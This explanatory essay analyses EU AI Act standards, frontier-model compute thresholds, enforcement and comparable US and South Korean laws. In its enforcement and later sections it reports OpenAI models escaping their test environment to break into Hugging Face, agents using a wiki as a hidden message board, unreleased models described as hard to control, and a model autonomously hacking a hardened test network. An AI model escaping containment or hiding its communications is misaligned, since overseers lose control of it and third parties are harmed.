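The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in broad terms, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how a "harmonised standard" comes about:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations, stating which legal requirements it wants standards to cover. It made its first formal request for the AI Act in May 2023, according to its Joint Research Centre. The subjects now number ten, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
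2. A joint committee of two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. Experts from companies, universities and campaign groups join this committee, JTC 21, through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but don't take part in the drafting.
3. National bodies and other interested parties comment on each draft in a public enquiry, and a formal vote normally follows.
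4. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. An annex shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

After that, the authorities must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A vendor of CV-ranking software may ignore the standard and show in some other way that it complies. If it follows the standard, an authority that thinks the software breaks those requirements has to prove it.

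### One standard ready, the others late

By October 2025 the work was so far behind schedule that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. They asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the public enquiry on a draft went well, they would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

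The first, EN 18286, sets out how providers of high-risk systems should organise quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published the reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers only one of the ten subjects, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The risk management standard went out for comment in May 2026, and the cybersecurity standard was also still a draft in mid-2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards from the committee and 35 in development. That total overstates the progress because it includes documents such as a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

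CEN and CENELEC adopted that first standard only three weeks before the original start of the Annex III duties, and the Commission recognised it ten weeks after. If the duties had begun on time, companies would have had to interpret most of the requirements themselves and risk paying for work that a later standard made obsolete. When legislators postponed the duties in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Omnibus, they wrote that late standards and slow national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date risked increasing costs significantly.

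The delay also affects the Act's spread abroad, because a foreign government or company that wanted to borrow the EU's technical detail in 2025 would have found no finished standard.

### Crossing a border without a parliament

CEN and CENELEC's members include the standards bodies of seven countries outside the EU: Britain, Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland and Turkey. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a CEN-CENELEC draft standard, notes that under the organisations' rules, members give a European standard the status of a national standard without changing it. Britain and Switzerland have decided against a law like the AI Act, but they can still end up with national standards written to support the Act.

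British employers can choose whether to buy software that meets EN 18286, because a national standard is not a law. Meeting the standard also doesn't prove compliance with any British AI law. But a customer can require it in a contract, and an auditor can sell certificates for it. BSI, Britain's national standards body, already promotes EN 18286 and sells certification services around the world.

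Standards can also spread through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements with both to avoid duplicate work, according to The European Files. They can adopt an international standard in full or develop one jointly with the international bodies, as they are doing for AI system logging. If both sides publish the same text, standards bodies in South Korea or Vietnam can adopt it as an international standard without a vote in parliament. Companies there may never learn that it also supports an EU law.

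For quality management, however, the EU chose not to use the international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new one. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* calls the resulting standard, EN 18286, "home-grown".

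According to *EN 18286*, a BSI presentation by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), an auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether the organisation governs AI responsibly, while an auditor using EN 18286 checks whether the provider's procedures ensure that each of its AI systems complies with the AI Act. The two standards overlap heavily on matters such as planning and managers' responsibilities, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose among many of its controls and doesn't require it to report serious incidents to the authorities. A vendor could therefore get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without deciding which EU risk tier its CV-ranking software belongs to, so these certificates are not evidence that the tiers are spreading.

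EN 18286 is better evidence, but it is limited because it sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must do and leaves the classification to the Act. Naderi and colleagues checked each clause to see whether a company with no high-risk systems could use the standard. They judged that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of it and another 37% after some reinterpretation, while the remaining 16% lost its meaning without the legal duties. They also warned that a certificate might mean very little for such a company, because the standard defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements.

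In the same presentation, BSI advises companies to list all their AI systems and classify them by the AI Act's risk levels. If a British company does this for products it sells only in Britain, the categories will have spread through an auditor's checklist. There are no figures on how many companies do so. BSI has a commercial interest in the advice, and on one slide it wrongly tells clients that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system in the EU will need an outside assessment.

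### Almada and Radu's side effect

Almada and Radu expected the AI Act to have a limited Brussels Effect, mainly on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that the EU should also worry about the Act spreading, because that could weaken the human rights, democracy and rule of law that the EU says it wants to promote.

The problem starts with the EU's limited powers over fundamental rights. Because of those limits, it based most of the Act on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety law. Weighing the probability of harm against its severity works well for a toy that might choke a child, but less well when many small harms add up. A CV ranker may do little damage to each applicant it marks down for a gap in their work history. If most large employers use similar software, some people may never get an interview, but no single vendor's risk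 assessment would show it.

Companies and standards bodies then have to turn broad legal principles into software requirements. Almada and Radu object that private bodies do much of this work in technical language, with little public involvement. In January 2025, critics questioned the Commission about the transparency of the European standards organisations and the mix of experts on JTC 21, according to a European Ombudsman document. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, so the process isn't entirely closed. But the decision to skip some formal votes strengthens the critics' case.

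The draft risk management standard supports part of the argument. It is based on "product-safety-focused risk management", according to its introduction. It requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify a level. A non-binding annex discusses how to set these criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The vendor of a CV ranker would have to decide how much risk of unfair rejection to accept, with some guidance but no fixed limit.

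Almada and Radu described two ways the Act's weaknesses could spread. Companies could follow the EU's technical requirements worldwide and, like their customers, assume that this is enough to protect people's rights. Harms that the requirements miss would then be discovered only after people had suffered them. Governments short of technical expertise could also copy the Act, even though they have the power to legislate on rights directly. Almada and Radu thought this less likely than spread through companies. They also feared that the EU's efforts to align the Council of Europe's convention with the Act would weaken the treaty best placed to fill the gaps.

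So far, few companies are known to apply the EU AI Act's risk tiers to products they sell only outside Europe, and the governments that borrowed from the Act changed it freely. Whether adopting the tiers helps a country also depends on what it would have done otherwise. Product-safety checks on hiring software are an improvement for a country that had no rules for it, but they may do harm if legislators adopt them in place of stronger rights.

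### What the convention and data protection law can add

The best reply to Almada and Radu is that the AI Act was meant to protect rights alongside other laws, including data protection law. The Omnibus restates that the Act leaves the GDPR intact, apart from specific provisions on using personal data to correct bias and to test systems under supervision. An applicant rejected by a machine alone can use the GDPR to demand that a person review the decision, whatever the software's risk tier. South Korea, Vietnam, Peru and Kazakhstan all have data protection laws, so none relies only on what it borrowed from the AI Act.

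These laws don't fill every gap. The GDPR's right to human intervention may not help an applicant if a recruiter made the final choice, even if the recruiter only glanced at the ranking. Individual complaints also don't easily reveal a pattern across many employers.

The convention could help with that, because its principles are not limited to personal data or a list of high-risk uses. It also has chapters on legal remedies and on managing risks and impacts, according to the article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The committee that negotiated it drafted HUDERIA, a method for assessing effects on human rights and democracy, which covers more than the safety of a single product.

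For now this half of the reply is weaker, because the convention isn't in force and because, inside the EU, it will depend largely on the AI Act, whose weaknesses it is supposed to make up for. The convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to them through the Act, adding that other EU laws might contribute. Norway, which also has to adopt the Act, declared instead that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private companies. If Norway ratifies, it could show whether the convention and the Act can work side by side.

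## How laws define a dangerous frontier model

The AI Act classifies general-purpose models by their capabilities rather than by its four risk tiers, and it uses the amount of training computation as a first estimate of those capabilities. California, New York and South Korea also define frontier models partly by computation, but their threshold is ten times higher than the EU's.

### How a model becomes a systemic-risk model

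The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and able to significantly affect the EU market. The effect may come from a model's wide reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

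According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can enter the category in two ways. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which means matching or exceeding the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The second is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

For most language models, engineers estimate training computation at about six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Take a model with 50 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

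6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations falls just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the developer then spends 2 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption of systemic risk applies. When a developer shrinks a large model into a cheaper one, the Commission includes the computation used for the large model in deciding whether the small one counts as general-purpose, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

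A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so most will know before training ends that they will cross it. With the notification, a developer can argue that its model is an exception. For instance, a developer whose expensive training run went badly could submit test results showing that its model is far behind the leading models. The model stays in the category unless the Commission accepts the argument.

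Designation is the second way to classify a model. It allows the Commission to include a model below the computation threshold, and the provider can challenge the decision, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Annex XIII lists the criteria, beginning with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* shows. The others include the model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

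A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it should consider designating. Designation could therefore cover a small, efficient and dangerous model, but only after officials or scientists have noticed it. To have a designation reversed, a provider must give the Commission detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must also test their models, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect their models against theft and attack.

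### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The Act leaves those duties vague, and a Code of Practice published on 10 July 2025 supplies much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for systemic-risk models. Developers that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks:

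- that a model helps someone to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- that people lose control of the model;
- that it enables serious cyberattacks;
- that it manipulates people on a large scale or in high-stakes decisions.

They must also look for other systemic risks. None of the four is listed in Annex III, and a model that ranked CVs fairly and accurately could still be dangerous in all four ways.

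For each risk, the developer decides in advance which capabilities would make the model too dangerous without further safeguards. It then tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports to the Commission's AI Office before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the largest American developers, describes one test for biological risk in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. If the group with the model succeeds much more often, the model adds to the danger.

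The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying itself out of the company's control), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included 26 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list.

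A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same duties under the Act, but it has to find its own way to show that it complies. Meta's refusal is therefore weak evidence of whether it accepts the EU's category, since the Act applies that category to any Meta model above the threshold anyway. The signatures don't prove voluntary adoption either, because the companies that signed wanted to sell in Europe. It would be better evidence if a developer prepared a Code-style report for a model it released only in the US.

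### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

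Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a company can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering anything, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

The AI Office supervises these models directly, so it does not have to wait for national authorities. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about the contact points they should have set up by August 2025, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But the Office is small, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

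The first test of the EU's rules came early, in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers and required those with systemic-risk models to answer extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Most requests went to companies not already in informal contact with the Office, so they may have missed the best-known developers. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one.

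In early September OpenAI admitted that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, which its leaders had reportedly known for weeks. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, refused to say when the report had arrived. That date is needed to judge whether OpenAI met its deadline. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A day later, Regnier said of the Commission's powers that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models."

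So far the Commission seems to have relied on questions, tests and warnings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An October issue of the same newsletter reported criticism in Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement. But the Commission appears to be preparing for long cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a total of ten years.

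### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American state law on the safety of frontier models to take effect. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53, but in December Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that brought it close to California's law. South Korea's rule is a short article in its AI Framework Act, separate from the Act's "high-impact" category.

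| | EU | California | New York, as amended | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26, with two further conditions |
| Company size | Any | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | Any |
| Harm threshold | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | As in California | No figure |
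| Main duties | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, send results to the ministry |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won, for ignoring an order |
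| Start | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 |

California's harm threshold applies only if the model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. These match three of the four risks in the EU's Code. The fourth, manipulation, is not on California's list. The EU's definition also covers damage to fundamental rights and society that can't be measured in deaths or dollars.

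The size test matters most for young companies. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would have all the duties for systemic-risk models in the EU. In California, it would have to publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. California exempts companies with little revenue from that requirement, although low revenue does not make a company's model safer.

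Fines differ even more. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. SB 53 also gives California no power to stop a release. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's amendments removed the ban.

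South Korea's definition is the narrowest. Besides meeting the threshold, a system must use the most advanced technology of its time and be able to broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, the ministry thought no model anywhere met all three conditions.

### What each line catches

The gap between 10^25 and 10^26 operations can matter because not every leading model is far above both. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN (2026)), some of these models advanced the frontier when they were released, and many used "considerably less". The count includes reinforcement learning, so it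 is close to what the laws measure.

| Model | Training operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Yes, unless they used less than a tenth of that | No |
| A model trained with 10^27 | 10^27 | Yes | Yes |

The DeepSeek figure comes from the six-operations rule, with 37 billion parameters active for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens.

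A threshold of 10^26 operations therefore excludes most of a leading developer's recent models. Anthropic still has to publish a safety framework in California if one of its models is above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above it. But SB 53 doesn't require reports on models below the threshold or on incidents involving them.

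Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The incident involved two OpenAI models, and McCandlish also said that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute its rivals use, so his argument is not firm evidence of how much compute was used to train them.

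McCandlish expected that lowering an American threshold to 10^25 would cover more Claude models. The published statement gives only an upper limit on their training compute, so a few might fall below 10^25 too. Anthropic has proposed that threshold for large developers since June 2026, having earlier supported 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point. It thinks the change would affect it more than most of its competitors because it trains models more efficiently.

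David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, argues that a threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden small developers, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. His figure for leading models, 10^27, is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure, although other companies may well use more. The cost of reaching the threshold is a better guide to which developers it would cover. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Sacks's objection therefore has some force against the EU's rule, which has no size test, but much less against Anthropic's proposal, which covers only large developers.

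As training becomes more efficient, more capable models will soon fall below both thresholds. Nesov guesses that some new training methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient as those before them. A developer using them could match a model that had needed 2 × 10^26 operations with about 7 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. A second gain of that size would reduce the requirement to 2.2 × 10^25, and a third to 7.4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold as well. The tenfold difference between the two thresholds is equivalent to about two such gains.

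A threshold can miss capable models, and the laws allow for this to different degrees. The European Commission must adjust its threshold when technology changes, and it can designate models in the meantime. California's technology department will make yearly recommendations from 2027, but only the legislature can change the threshold. A threshold can also cover a mediocre model if its developer used compute inefficiently. The EU lets that developer contest the presumption, but California's SB 53 has no such procedure.

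### Who borrowed from whom

American policy included a compute threshold before European law did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 that December. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same number and phrase, so the state evidently took its definition from the order. South Korea's statute, much like the EU's, refers to the cumulative computation used in training, but it left the number to a decree, and the ministry chose the American figure of 10^26.

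The idea of judging a model by dangerous capabilities came mainly from companies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions within eight months. Open Philanthropy notes that 16 companies signed commitments on frontier safety at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The EU's Code made this practice part of how companies comply with a law, and California's SB 53 made publishing such a policy compulsory. California can't have got the idea from the Code, because a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would already have required written safety protocols.

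This complicates Greenleaf's use of Anthropic as an example of a company extending EU rules worldwide. Anthropic had a framework of this kind almost two years before the Code existed. The rules it accepted by signing the Code resembled its own policy, and much of what it does outside Europe would probably be the same if the EU had never legislated.

American drafters also copy one another. New York took most of its amended text from California. A federal bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says Politico found that the wording mirrors California's laws. The Commission can already restrict a model without showing that 50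 people are in imminent danger. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's text is also weaker than a rival American bill, the FRONTIER Act, and could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

Two company decisions may reflect European influence. In September 2025, two months after the EU's Code named "harmful manipulation" as a risk, Google DeepMind added a category with the same name to its safety framework. DeepMind attributed the addition to its research, but it also had good reason to read the Code. OpenAI, by contrast, had stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework that April. Anthropic has also proposed the EU's threshold of 10^25 for American law. McCandlish's stated reason is that models have become more efficient, and a company looking for a lower round number would probably have chosen 10^25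 anyway.

American officials supplied the kind of threshold this category uses, and companies supplied the capability tests, so the EU did not export the category. The EU added enforceable duties, large fines and a regulator with access to the models. The American states and South Korea have copied these additions least.

### Measuring ability instead of computation

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure, perplexity, because computation is becoming a poorer guide. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Developers usually use its logarithm, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It uses private code that it keeps out of the training data.

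GPT-3.5 had a prediction loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, the models' average uncertainty about the next token (perplexity) fell from the equivalent of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.1. A small change in loss can thus accompany a very large change in what a model can do, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

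Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models met an agreed milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the idea as a way to further a White House accord on superintelligence, in which the companies had agreed to develop safety standards.

A perplexity threshold has one clear advantage over a compute threshold, which is that a developer can't get under it by pretraining more efficiently. Efficiency reduces the computation used but doesn't worsen the model's perplexity. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity measures only pretraining, and that scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three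 years apart, because most of the progress between them came from training after pretraining.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses, and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. But it has serious faults as the basis for a limit. Each company tests on its own code, so nobody can compare OpenAI's 0.76 with an Anthropic score. A developer could also game the measure. Kaplan's strongest objection is that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. A limit on loss would treat the two models the same and encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path.

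A compute threshold misses gains in efficiency. A loss limit catches efficient pretraining but misses reinforcement learning, which a compute threshold counts. A law could use both, with capability tests for what they miss, but someone would also need to check the numbers. OpenAI's proposal named no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan suggested placing independent evaluators inside the companies. The EU already has the legal power to demand a model and test it, but it doesn't yet have many people to do so.

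A bill in the US Congress would define the danger without a compute threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and also AI systems with certain "precursor" traits, so that the ban would take effect before anyone had built superintelligence. A developer could not avoid the ban by training with less compute. But deciding whether a system has one of these traits is harder than counting the operations used to train it, and products already on sale may have traits that seemed remote to the drafters. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people use today. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

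## Whether spreading the tiers helps or distorts frontier safety

A government can copy the AI Act's four risk tiers without copying the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. How that would affect frontier safety depends partly on which dangerous systems the tiers cover. Five examples help illustrate that coverage: a hiring tool, a companion chatbot, a model that can break into a well-defended network, a freely downloadable model that someone has adapted for misuse, and a powerful model that its developer never releases.

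The last column of the table describes a hypothetical government that translated the tiers and their lists in 2024 and took nothing else from EU law. Real copies are less exact, since South Korea and Vietnam both rewrote the lists.

| System | The EU's four tiers alone | The full AI Act | A 2024 copy of the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks CVs | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Companion chatbot | Transparency duties; banned if it seriously manipulates or exploits users | The same, plus duties for the developer of the underlying model | As under the tiers alone |
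| Model that can hack a hardened network | Transparency duties at most | Systemic-risk model | Transparency duties at most |
| Downloadable model adapted for misuse | Nothing for cyberattacks; banned for making sexual images of real people without consent | The same, plus duties for the original developer | Nothing for either use |
| Model used only inside its company | Usually nothing | Usually nothing until the developer prepares to release it | Usually nothing |

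### The legal reason for each answer

The hiring tool is easy to classify because Annex III names recruitment. A country that copied the list and set an early start date could enforce the duties for listed uses before the EU, where they begin in December 2027.

A companion chatbot, which offers friendship or romance, matches no entry in Annex III. Article 50's duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI doesn't apply where this is already obvious, as it usually is on an app sold as an AI girlfriend. The separate duty to disclose emotion recognition may not apply either. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data such as a face or a voice, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A chatbot that infers from typed messages that a user is lonely falls outside that definition.

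The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people could still apply to the chatbot, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot materially distorted someone's behaviour in a way that caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere* (2026), two lawyers at DLA Piper note that the Act treated ordinary chatbots as a standard example of lower risk, and that chatbots are now at the centre of lawsuits and of claims that they cause psychosis.

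A model that hacks networks already exists. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that an earlier test network was small and weakly defended, while Zero Energy had stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in.

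| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the result therefore doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company. It still shows an ability that hardly anyone would call minimal risk.

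The EU's tiers have almost nothing to do with that ability. They classify a system by its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and OpenAI sells a general assistant. The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III covers AI that helps keep a power grid or water supply safe, not AI that could attack one. Under the tiers, providers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only for systems that are already high-risk. Except under the new bans on sexual images, foreseeable misuse doesn't move a system into a higher tier.

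Under the full Act, GPT-6.2 Astra should count as a systemic-risk model regardless of its training compute, because its abilities match those of the most advanced models. Cyberattacks are among the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must always assess.

OpenAI has its own category for this danger, and rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The company gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and the institute said its own results supported the rating. An Annex III classification depends on how a customer uses the model, whereas OpenAI's rating stays the same whether the customer uses it to write poems or to test a bank's defences.

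Article 2(12) of the Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or transparency duties. Someone who adapts a downloadable model of this kind to write malicious software is breaking criminal law in most countries, but has no duties under the tiers. The full Act applies to the original developer if the model is powerful enough. It rarely applies to the person who adapts the model, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines normally treat that person as a provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training computation, and fine-tuning needs far less.

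The developer of a downloadable model can test it and add safeguards before release, but others can remove the safeguards from their own copies, and no regulator can recall those copies. The AI Security Institute estimated that in 2025 the cyber abilities of downloadable models were six to ten months behind those of the leading models, and it has since found a smaller gap. If the gap stays below ten months, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber abilities before the end of 2027. However, the institute warned that its finding is not a basis for predicting whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

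### The model that stays inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how serious the problems are.

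The AI Act applies to a general-purpose model when its provider places it on the EU market. It excludes research, testing and development before that point, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out prototypes not yet on the market. A company that uses its best model only internally, to write code and design the next model, has probably not placed it on the market anywhere. But the Act's preamble exempts internal use only if that use isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer whose internal model writes most of the code for its public products might not meet the first condition, but no court has yet ruled on this.

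Selling the model's output in Europe might not change much. The Act applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use the output of their AI, but that clause covers systems, not models, so the tiers and their lists of uses would still determine the classification. If OpenAI used an uncontrollable internal model to rank applicants for jobs in its Dublin office, the system would be high-risk because it ranked applicants, and it would be classified the same way if the model were controllable.

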